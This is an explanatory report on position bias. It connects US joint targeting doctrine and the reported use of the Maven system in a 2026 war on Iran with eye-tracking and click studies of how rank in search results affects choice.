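# Position bias in ranked lists and in machine-prioritized target queues

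## How target lists are ranked and where people approve them

Position bias is the effect that an item's place in a list has on its chance of being selected, regardless of its quality. Researchers have measured it on search pages, in online shops and on ballots. Armed forces now use software that ranks possible targets for people to approve, and targets near the top of the list may win approval more often than they should. Nobody is known to have published a measurement of this, so most of the evidence has to come from other settings.

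An invented example shows what one would have to measure. A search engine returns three pages on how to renew a passport. Pages A and B give the same complete, current instructions, while page C is two years out of date. The engine shows them in the order A, B, C, and of 100 people who search, 60 open A, 25 open B and 15 open C. The next day it shows another 100 people the same pages, changing only the order to B, A, C, and 60 open B while 25 open A.

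An item's rank is the place it holds in an ordered list, with 1 at the top, so page A fell from rank 1 to rank 2 overnight. Its merit is how well it deserves selection by the standard that should decide, which on a search page is relevance to what the person wanted to know. A and B have equal merit. The position bias between the top two places is therefore the whole of the difference:

P(open A | rank 1) − P(open A | rank 2) = 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35

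Page C's low readership is harder to explain. It was both the worst page and always the last one, so we can't separate the effects of quality and position using these numbers. Most ranked lists have the same problem. Whoever built the ranking tried to put the better items on top, so rank and merit are correlated, and a record of choices made in one fixed order doesn't show how much of the top item's success came from its merit rather than its position.

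How much rank can affect the outcome also depends on what people must do with the list. The passport searchers each picked one page, so every reader A gained was a reader B lost. When an editor fills five slots from forty submissions, a weak piece at rank 3 can take the place of a strong one at rank 30 that the editor never reached. A passport officer gives each application its own yes or no, and could in principle approve all of them or none. Under this item-by-item approval, one applicant's success doesn't reduce the next applicant's chances, and if the officer really reads every file, a low rank can't keep one from being seen. Rank might still matter, for example because the officer tires late in the pile or takes a high rank as a sign of something about the file. Those would be different mechanisms, so a finding about clicks doesn't automatically apply to them.

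Military targeting contains more than one of these tasks, at different points in the process and in different hands.

### A target's way to the commander

*Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for targeting by several services under one joint force commander, sets out the US procedure. The Pentagon restricts the current edition, so outsiders have to rely on the 2018 one, and details may have changed since. The cycle has six phases: (1) the commander sets objectives and guidance; (2) staff develop and prioritize targets; (3) they analyze which weapons or other means would work; (4) the commander decides and planners assign forces; (5) units plan and carry out the missions; and (6) analysts assess the results. Ranking and approval happen mostly in phases 2 and 4.

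Suppose analysts notice a coastal radar station that helps an enemy aim its missiles. Someone nominates it for development and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational, planning and legal information about it. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the radar moves to the candidate target list, which is for entities in development that nobody has yet validated.

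The commander can then have the target vetted by asking the intelligence agencies whether the radar is correctly identified in its folder. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs intend it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and draw resources away from the risky cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander.

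The next step is validation. A board or similar body considers whether the radar meets the objectives and criteria in the commander's guidance, and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fire. If the radar passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if limits apply to how the force may attack it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs say is not a target list. During validation, nobody has to decide whether the radar matters more than another target, such as a nearby fuel depot.

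That comparison starts when the components (the air, land, maritime and other forces under the joint commander) nominate targets. Each picks several targets from the many on the validated lists that it wants engaged in a set period, such as the period of one air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. Staff, normally in the air component, then merge the nominations into a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list, or JIPTL. Of the six kinds of target list in the 2018 edition, only the JIPTL's definition includes an order of priority. If the draft holds more targets than the force can engage, staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out.

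Whether a radar should rank above a depot depends first on the commander's objectives, because a target inherits priority from the objective it serves. Analysts also weigh how vulnerable the target is and how critical it is to the larger system it belongs to, which includes how soon the enemy would feel the loss and how long repairs would take. Merit is harder to define here than on a search page because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a target's "real importance lies in its relationship to other targets" in the same system. If two radars cover the same stretch of coast, destroying only one may achieve very little. The Joint Chiefs also warn that taking a single target off a list can make the rest of the list ineffective. So the merit of the item at rank 12 may depend on what happens to the item at rank 40, and a ranking that scores each target separately won't account for this.

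A ranking by military value orders targets by how much attacking each one would achieve. It contains no information about whether a force may legally attack a target at all, which is a threshold question rather than a matter of degree.

The finished draft goes to the joint force commander, often through a coordination board that includes the staff and the components. Planners explain the reasoning behind the selections and normally brief the plan in summary. The commander then approves the draft, rejects it, or approves it with modifications. The decision applies to the list as a whole, so one approval covers both the radar at rank 12 and the depot at rank 140.

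Targets with a high risk of civilian harm or political fallout can go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a separate decision. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, meaning important or dangerous enough to divert forces from other work. The commander is also ultimately responsible for validating targets, but can delegate both validation and approval of the joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL). Units check targets again before they fire. They need not follow the JIPTL's priority order, because some targets must be attacked early only to open the way to others. A faster procedure, dynamic targeting, handles targets that turn up during the day and can also cover validated targets that were not included in the JIPTL.

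The commander normally approves the whole list at once, so an approval rate at each rank means little for that decision. A position effect could appear only in which entries the commander questions or removes, and later in which targets the force goes on to attack. At validation, reviewers decide on each target separately, so it makes sense to measure approval rate by rank there, provided they receive the candidates in some order of priority. In the 2018 procedure, however, the JIPTL ranking comes after validation.

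### Where Maven comes in

A decision-support system is software that analyzes data and makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to people. The Pentagon's main one for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a detailed public description of the system.

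Maven combines many streams of intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. On the same screen, a user can then select a detection, compare nearby aircraft or other strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. As CSIS describes it, the workflow's algorithm ranks the assets that could carry out a strike after the user has picked the target.

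Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says that Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards. Maven does some of the target generation before a war, when it cross-references military databases and open sources. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the article describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, which weapons specialists, lawyers and planners then work through.

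The gain in speed is large. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison measures output rather than accuracy, for which the public evidence is thinner and less favorable. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites US military tests in which, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts.

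### The figures from Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same number for what he calls a joint US-Israeli assault, so it is not quite certain whether the number includes Israeli strikes. The White House said on April 8 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that this total included 1,450 industrial targets, 1,500 air defense targets and more than 2,000 command and control targets.

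Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that workflows in Maven had enabled the US military to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. Stanley made it in a lawsuit over air pollution from data centers belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to argue that the military needs xAI's Grok model (The Debrief, 2026). He therefore had a reason to present Grok's contribution as large. He was describing the munitions used, and did not claim in that passage that Grok or Maven chose or ranked the targets.

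A thousand targets struck in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds; 2,000 in 96 hours is one about every three minutes; 13,000 in 38 days is some 340 a day. The time spent reviewing each target can't be calculated from these rates, because staff may have validated many of the targets months before the war, and several teams can review at once. That would require a log of when each reviewer opened and closed each target's folder, and no such log is public. Still, whoever approved these targets was dealing with lists far too long to hold in mind. The list of candidates may have been even longer. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, whom The Debrief quotes, wrote that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour.

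On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and officials told *The New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. No public information connects the strike with the school's place in a ranked list, so it is not evidence about the effect of rank.

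### Who puts the targets in order?

The public statements of named officials are mostly about speed and matching units to targets. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helps his staff sift data in seconds, and in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote he promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September doubted that human checks can keep pace. Neither Stanley nor Cooper says in these remarks that software sets the order in which people see targets.

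Press and research accounts go further. Tech Brew reports that Maven helped "pick and prioritize" the first day's targets, and describes a prioritized list that goes to a commander. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) that the military reportedly used AI to generate, locate and prioritize targets in Iran. In the most specific account, Klare reports that senior US officials said Maven was used to identify top-priority targets. He adds, without naming a source, that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

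That last claim matters most for position bias, but it is also the least well supported. It seems to conflict with Joshi's account in Defense One, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, coordinates Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets itself. Both could be true, because Klare is writing about Maven and Claude combined, and another component could do the ranking. Neither Klare nor Tech Brew explains how the software would score a target, or whether the people who validate targets see the ranking or only the commander does. I think it likely that Maven can sort targets by priority, but it is unknown how often anyone reviewed them in that order.

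The models inside Maven are changing too. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Stanley's declaration already credits Grok. Accounts from the spring of what Claude does in Maven may therefore be out of date. The military also wants options faster, and Tucker (2026) describes a tool for that purpose in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

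*MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the US military might use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, to rank targets, with people vetting the results. "Vetting" here means checking in the everyday sense, not the optional query to intelligence agencies in the 2018 doctrine. This arrangement would produce a target queue, a list of possible targets awaiting human review in an order wholly or partly set by software. It would also reverse the 2018 procedure, in which a board validates the radar station before anyone gives it a place on the JIPTL. In a target queue, the reviewer would already know that the software had ranked the radar station third when deciding whether to approve it.

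## Three views of what rank does to approval

People who write about military AI disagree about whether that knowledge would matter, and their arguments fall into what this report calls the steering, review and capacity views. On the steering view, a ranked list influences the people who approve it even though they have the final say. On the review view, the decision stays human as long as analysts, lawyers and commanders examine each target, and prioritizing targets is a normal part of a commander's job. On the capacity view, workload matters more than psychology, because when a list is longer than the staff can check, whoever sets the order decides what gets checked. Few of these writers discuss the order of a list, and most write about machine recommendations in general or about speed, so their arguments need an extra step before they apply to rank.

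It helps to split approval into two parts. Somebody has to examine the target, meaning look at it at all, and then has to say yes. For targets of equal merit,

P(approved | rank) = P(examined | rank) × P(approved | examined, rank)

Suppose reviewers open every file in the top ten and approve 80% of them. Around rank 100 they open only half the files, and again approve 80% of the ones they open. The share of all files approved falls from 80% to 40%, though nobody judged the lower targets more harshly. It would fall just as far if reviewers opened every file around rank 100 but approved only 40% of them. The capacity view concerns the share of files opened, while the steering view concerns both that share and the approval rate among opened files. The review view holds that neither should depend on rank if the staff follow their own rules.

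### The list steers the people who approve it

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, analysts ask a system to find and prioritize targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks a priority target from the list and asks for ways to strike it. By the time an officer authorizes the strike, the software has already determined which targets the analyst saw, with what information and in what order, without overriding anyone's decision.

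The ranked list appears only in the example. Rosen and Anderson-Samways then describe three psychological risks: automation bias (trusting the output too much and checking it too little), confirmation bias, and leaving the reasoning to the system. All three could arise with a single recommendation, without a list. One of their technical risks does concern order. If training rewards a slightly wrong goal, a system may learn to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above valuable ones. Reviewers might be slow to notice, because the files at the top would hold up when they checked them, and a high approval rate there would look like proof that the ranking worked.

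In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the lawyers Dorsey and Bo argue that such systems do more than assist. They conclude from reports of Israel's use of them since October 2023 that the software takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could "constrain or even exclude" meaningful human involvement. Their argument is about how targets get onto a list, so it would hold even if the list were in random order.

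Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, come closer to discussing rank. They describe a "choice architecture", an arrangement of information and options that shapes what people decide, in which officers increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. They want to keep some friction in the process because delay gives people time to doubt and verify. They list prioritizing among the software's functions, but they mention it as a source of speed. They don't claim that a target at rank 1 is approved more easily than an equal one at rank 50.

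Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the human may become a passive approver. They also point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. Anyone who thinks rank steers approval therefore has to explain why a high rank would make a person more likely to act.

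One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgments toward it. Legal scholars have suggested that an algorithm which puts someone at the top of a target list may anchor the commander's view of that person's military value. This argument concerns order itself, but so far it is only a suggestion. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, addresses anchoring by confidence scores and wants systems to hide them until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. List position often conveys the same information as a score, so this precaution would seem to make sense for rank too, though Talbert does not extend it that far.

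Talbert's main argument is about the triage trap, in which a commander sees only one target and can only approve or refuse it. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Telling people to be skeptical won't help with the triage trap, so Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses and other targets, even if that makes them slower.

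This argument is about filtering, but Talbert's own experience shows how a low rank can have nearly the same result. In a training exercise, he was on the team playing the enemy, which used an AI system to monitor a hotel's surveillance cameras. When a man in a simple disguise left by a side door with his head down, the system gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted more confident matches elsewhere. The feed remained available, but an analyst rewound it and recognized the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had gone. Talbert offers this one anecdote as an illustration, not as proof, and the analyst was searching video rather than approving strikes. Still, it is the most concrete example any of these writers gives of order affecting what a person looked at.

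### Separate review keeps the decision human

Admiral Brad Cooper gave the official American answer in a statement on March 11, when US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran. He promised that humans will make the final decisions but did not address the order of targets. He also said that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise", according to DefenseScoop. That means something has selected what the leaders see, which is what worries Talbert.

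Two retired generals who spoke to Task & Purpose make a better case than the slogan does. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his forces collected far more information than their analysts could process and often left much of it unused. He favors AI in target selection for that reason. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, separates AI that supports the kill chain, the process of finding and striking a target, from AI that controls it. He cares most about whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Neither general discusses the order in which targets are listed. But Votel's recollection is a fair reply to the steering view, because commanders without such software also saw only what the available analysts had managed to get through.

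Deptula's test resembles the official US standard in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not decision-support systems. It can therefore serve as a benchmark for a target queue but does not govern one.

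The argument that priority order reflects military judgment rests on the doctrine that targets get their priority from the commander's objectives. If the commander wants the enemy's coastal missiles disabled first, a staff that spends more time on the radar station than on the fuel depot is following orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn against "servicing a list of targets" without regard to the intended effects. When a strike may kill or injure noncombatants, they say, the decision to authorize it must not be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That rule is about casualty estimates, but the same caution could reasonably apply to a priority score.

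Ordered options are also much older than Maven. The Joint Chiefs expect targeting staff to work out several ways of attacking each target and rank them by effectiveness. If order sways people, it presumably did so when staff officers made the lists by hand. That is a good reason not to treat ranking as peculiar to AI, although it doesn't show that ranking is harmless.

A commander's authority over priorities covers the software's ranking only if the ranking reflects those priorities. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list reporting likely threats and relaying "priority for engagement" among the things a decision-support system might do for an Army corps officer. Relaying the commander's priority, as doctrine calls for, is different from calculating a new one from sensor data, but the officer might see the same list on the screen in both cases.

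The most detailed official description of item-by-item approval comes from Israel's military, the IDF (2024), which published it in response to press reports about two of its tools and last updated it in October 2026. One tool, Habsora, suggests physical objects that may have links to an armed group. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the result. A separate operational commander then hears from officers of several professions and decides whether to strike. Each strike requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian damage, and the rules forbid approving strikes by category. The other tool, Lavender, is a database about members of armed groups, and the IDF says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

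In principle, this leaves little room for rank to matter. The IDF does not say whether analysts receive Habsora's suggestions in a particular order. It does say that both tools are meant to focus the analyst on information likely to be relevant, and the independent examination begins after they have done so. The IDF's account also describes the rules, but not how long analysts spent on each file. Talbert cites press reports, which he calls politically contested, that operators spent little time on each target Lavender proposed. The IDF calls it completely false that either tool selects targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully.

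The review view could also be defended with an argument that none of these officials makes. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A building needs some military value to be a lawful target, but this second test also depends on how much value it has. If an enemy headquarters and a minor supply store are both lawful targets with the same number of civilians nearby, a commander could properly approve a strike on the headquarters and refuse one on the store. A list ranked by military value would also place the headquarters higher, so approvals would follow rank even without bias. A higher approval rate at the top of a list therefore does not by itself prove bias. It would be suspicious if a high rank made reviewers less careful about checking whether the building really was a headquarters.

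### Capacity decides what gets reviewed

The review view assumes that reviewers have time to check. As Human Rights Watch argued in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), attacks at the speed and scale that AI allows can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and an armed force that deliberately cuts the time for checking can't use the lack of time as an excuse.

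Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that scale would be a danger even if every target were lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back, partly because they lacked the means to attack everything. He compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With that many targets available, a force could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky calls this a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies would destroy much less without the software.

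He does not discuss order either, and his argument does not depend on it. If a force could properly review and strike all 18,000 targets, rank would affect only which targets came first. The claim that whoever sets the order decides what gets reviewed is a reconstruction from his concern about pace and some remarks in US doctrine.

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that a target can be validated and nominated and still miss the JIPTL, and that the need for intelligence collection has generally exceeded the capacity for it. They also advise that only prioritized targets should get the most detailed weapons analysis. They present this as a sensible way to save effort, and it is, but it also means that a target's priority affects how much the staff know about it. A target that starts high on the list gets more analysis, which makes its file better and easier to approve. Anyone who later compared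 the files would find the top targets better documented, but would not see that their rank was part of the reason.

Something like this shortage may have existed in the Iran database before the war. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Analysts were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, he said, but records went for years without review. These are one man's allegations, but if they are right, whoever decided which records to update first also decided which errors anyone had a chance to catch. Woodcock and Dorsey do not say how the agency made that choice.

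A shortage of reviewers does not always make order important. Suppose software adds 50 candidates a day and the staff can examine 30 of them properly. If they start at the top and leave 20 for later, and new high-priority candidates go ahead of those 20 the next day, some files may never be opened. Training reviewers to resist machine advice would do nothing for those files. If the staff instead hurry through all 50, giving each about 60% of the time it needs, rank would matter much less, but mistakes could occur anywhere on the list. Human Rights Watch, like Woodcock and Dorsey, is mainly worried about such haste, whereas the capacity view of rank applies only when files wait.

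The two outcomes also endanger different people. As long as the rules forbid a strike without approval, nobody attacks a target still waiting for review, so a low rank protects the people who live near that target. The risk is then to the force, which may have missed something important. When reviewers hurry, the people near a wrongly identified target are at risk.

### Where the views part

One of the four points of disagreement is whether a target's rank changes attention or judgment. On a search page, both usually favor the top results, since a person can't click on a result they never noticed. In target review, the two may have opposite effects. A reviewer who reads the top file closely, while still fresh, may find the reason to reject it, whereas a reviewer who trusts the ranking may approve it with little scrutiny. Extra attention at the top could therefore lower the approval rate there,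 and a flat approval rate across the list might result from two effects that cancel out.

The IDF's account relies on a separate verdict for each target. Critics want separate verdicts too, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the process. The two sides disagree about whether separate verdicts are enough to remove the effect of rank. Such verdicts end the competition between targets, but they don't prevent anchoring or fatigue. The direct test would be to give comparable reviewers the same file at different ranks and see whether their verdicts change.

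Some evidence that trained personnel resist machine advice counts against the steering view. Shereshevsky reports that he and two colleagues found no automation bias in an experiment on strike decisions. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of what appears to be the same research, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed an aversion to algorithms. But the experiment Shereshevsky describes compared advice from a machine with advice from human intelligence officers, and an officer who distrusts the machine may still start at the top of its list and be tired by the end.

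The last dispute, whether candidates arrive faster than reviewers can check them, is the easiest to settle in principle. It would require knowing how many candidates arrive each day, how many people review them and how long a proper review takes. If the reviewers can keep up, the argument is only about judgment. Otherwise, the steering view's concerns about trust and the review view's safeguards both apply only to the files that someone opens.

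## Do people pick the top result because they see it or because they trust it?

Web search offers good evidence on whether rank affects attention or judgment, because researchers have used eye trackers on search pages since about 2003. An eye tracker is a camera that uses reflections on the eye to work out where a person is looking. Someone who clicks the top result without looking further shows an effect of examination, but someone who looks at a better result lower down and still clicks the top one must have another reason. One possible reason is trust bias, which means judging an item better because the system placed it high.

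### The Cornell students

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students typed their own queries, and a proxy server removed the advertisements. In the first phase, 29 of 34 students produced usable eye-tracking data. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. How often they looked at a result dropped faster after rank 2 and was low and fairly even from rank 6 or 7 down, where they usually had to scroll.

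If clicks depended only on looking, two equally good results that people see equally often should get about the same number of clicks. But Google's first result is usually better than its second, so the students might have been choosing the better result. The second phase tested this with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected that the results had been manipulated. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising they looked.

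The crucial comparison uses pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. In the normal group, the result the judges preferred got 19 of 20 clicks when it was on top and 2 of 7 when it was second. In the swapped group, it got 15 of 16 clicks when it was on top and 7 of 17 when it was second. On pages where the judges saw no difference between the two, 20 of the 24 single clicks in these groups went to the top result. Those pages come closest to the passport example, in which two pages have equal merit.

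Joachims and colleagues conclude that the students trusted Google's ranking. Their evidence that rank swayed the choice is convincing, but the reason is less clear. Students viewed the top two results equally overall, but in the first phase, those who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. Some of the missing looks are probably recording errors, since the tracker also recorded no look at the top result before 9% of the clicks on it. Even so, many students seem to have clicked without comparing the results, and the counts of 19 in 20 and 2 in 7 include their clicks. Those counts cover only 27 clicks from a handful of people, and the statistical test treated every click as independent.

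The students did respond to the quality of the results. When the results were in reverse order, they looked at more of them, and the average rank of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

The best-known conclusion from this design comes from *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), which found that students strongly favored higher links even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Students who got a worse ranking examined it more closely but still succeeded less often. This is probably not independent evidence, because five of the six researchers also worked on the 2005 paper, and The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reported a sample of 22 undergraduates with ten questions each, which matches the second phase of the earlier study. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from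 Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues) also reports that the students took part for class credit and seemed more skilled at searching than the average user.

### Two reversed lists, in Germany and in Dublin

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a German university. Google's best result drew about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% when it was swapped with the second result and about 50% when it was last. The swap therefore cut its share by about 25 percentage points, although students looked at the top two results about equally often after the swap. But most students in the swapped group still picked the better result over the one above it, which the Cornell students usually hadn't done.

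Position was a better predictor than relevance of where the German students looked, but relevance was a much better predictor of what they clicked. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that searchers may have become more capable in ten years, or that their sample was unusual, since many of the students were taking library and information courses that may have covered web searching. The study may also have overstated the effect of relevance on clicks, because each student rated the results after finishing the task, and people may rate a page more highly once they have chosen it. The Cornell team used outside judges, who had not chosen among the results themselves.

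In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) asked 30 science undergraduates in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions using a convincing imitation of Google, which showed some lists in the normal order and others reversed. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks in its usual place and 10% at the bottom. The tenth result's share rose from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top, but would have risen to 70% if students had ignored content. So they were reacting to the poor results at the top, even though they all believed they were using Google. A separate group of 14 students, who ranked a sample of the results in shuffled order, largely agreed with Google about which were best.

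Half of the German students' first clicks went to the best result at the bottom of the page, compared with a tenth in Dublin. One likely reason is that the German students worked with fixed pages and couldn't type a new query. A Dublin student who disliked the first few results could search again instead of reading on.

Keane and colleagues doubt that trust explains their result. They favor satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing all of them. People who do this read from the top and stop early, so they never reach a good result at the bottom. The researchers also cite earlier work by two of them in which the top results kept their advantage in simple text lists. That weakens an explanation based on trust in Google, though people may expect any list to start with the best items. The Dublin study recorded clicks but not eye movements, so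 its data can't distinguish students who never saw the best result from those who saw it and passed it over.

### Seeing the best result and not clicking it

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web Search*, came closer to separating visibility from trust. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 50, each did 12 searches with prepared queries. The researchers chose one best result for each search and placed it at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. They varied its rank across participants so that every task appeared with its best result at all six ranks. Differences between ranks therefore can't come from some tasks having better answers than others.

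Half the tasks were navigational, which meant finding a particular website. The others were informational, and any page with the answer would do. The figures below, converted from the published percentages, are the number of people out of 18 who looked at the best result and the number who clicked it.

| Rank of the best result | Informational: looked | Informational: clicked | Navigational: looked | Navigational: clicked |
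|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

In the informational tasks, when the best result moved from first to second place, the number of people who looked at it stayed at 17, but clicks fell from 16 to 6. At fourth place, 16 people still looked and only 3 clicked. Failing to see the result can't explain these drops. Whether people see the result matters a great deal further down the list, since only 4 people looked at it when it was eighth.

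In the navigational tasks, by contrast, moving the best result from first to second place made no real difference, and even at rank 7 most of those who saw it clicked it. A person looking for a certain company's homepage can usually recognize it from the name and address, while someone looking for a fact has to guess from a few lines of text which page contains it. Rank seems to have influenced judgment most where it was hard to tell how good a result was, though the exact numbers are unreliable with only 18 people per cell.

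Guan and Cutrell suspect that people trusted the engine's order over their own sense of relevance, or looked less critically at the top results. Carelessness about the lower results is a weaker explanation, because people looked at the best result for about as long in informational tasks as in navigational ones. But people can look at a result without reading it carefully. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, in *Eyetracking in Online Search*, put the error of common trackers at 32 to 53 pixels on a standard screen, where a line of text is about 10 pixels high, so these trackers can show which result a person was looking at but not which line.

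Trying the top result first can also be sensible, even for someone who thinks the fourth looks better, because a wrong click on a search page wastes only a few seconds and the back button undoes it. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a searcher who knows that the ranking is informative but imperfect. In that model, stopping at the first result is sometimes the best policy. This kind of trust is a mistake only if the ranking is worse than the person believes, or if the person's job was to check it.

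Epstein and Robertson (2016) tested whether such trust is learned. In their study, 168 American voters did practice searches before looking up political candidates. For half the voters, the top result always held the correct answer during practice. For the others, the answer could be anywhere except the first two places. The two groups then behaved very differently in the political searches, so experience with one ranking changes how people use the next. But practice may have taught the voters where to look as well as whether to trust the top result. Examination and trust are not fully separate causes, because a person who trusts the order has less reason to read on.

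### A large experiment that measured trust directly

Most of these studies infer trust from clicks, but Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, asked participants about it. Across three online experiments, 3,196 participants saw a page of ten results for a question about Covid-19. The accurate results appeared in random order, so on average they were equally good at every rank. Participants had to scroll to the bottom before they could continue, and then clicked the one result they would use to answer the question.

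Each step down the page cut the odds of a click by about 16%, so the tenth result had about a fifth of the odds of the first. Rank still affected choice even though people had to bring the whole list onto the screen, although they could scroll past a result without reading it.

The researchers then showed the page again with one result highlighted in its original place, and asked how confident the participant was that the result was trustworthy. In the second and third experiments, they asked about the source instead. The answers did not vary with rank, whether or not the participant had clicked that result. When one of the top three results was false, only 2.6% of the people who saw it clicked it.

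Williams-Ceci and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for treating clicks as a measure of trust. But their own question doesn't quite match the trust that Pan and colleagues meant. A person can find ten health websites equally credible and still expect the search engine to have put the most useful one first. The experiment does show that rank can sway a choice among items without changing what people think of a single item when asked about it. This makes it harder to believe one version of the trust explanation, in which a high place makes an item look better in every respect.

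### Pages with an AI-written answer on top

Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ranked links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, had 36 people in Melbourne do ten searches each on imitation Google pages of this kind. Attention was still concentrated at the top left, and people went through the links in much the same way as in older studies. They engaged significantly more with the AI text than with the links.

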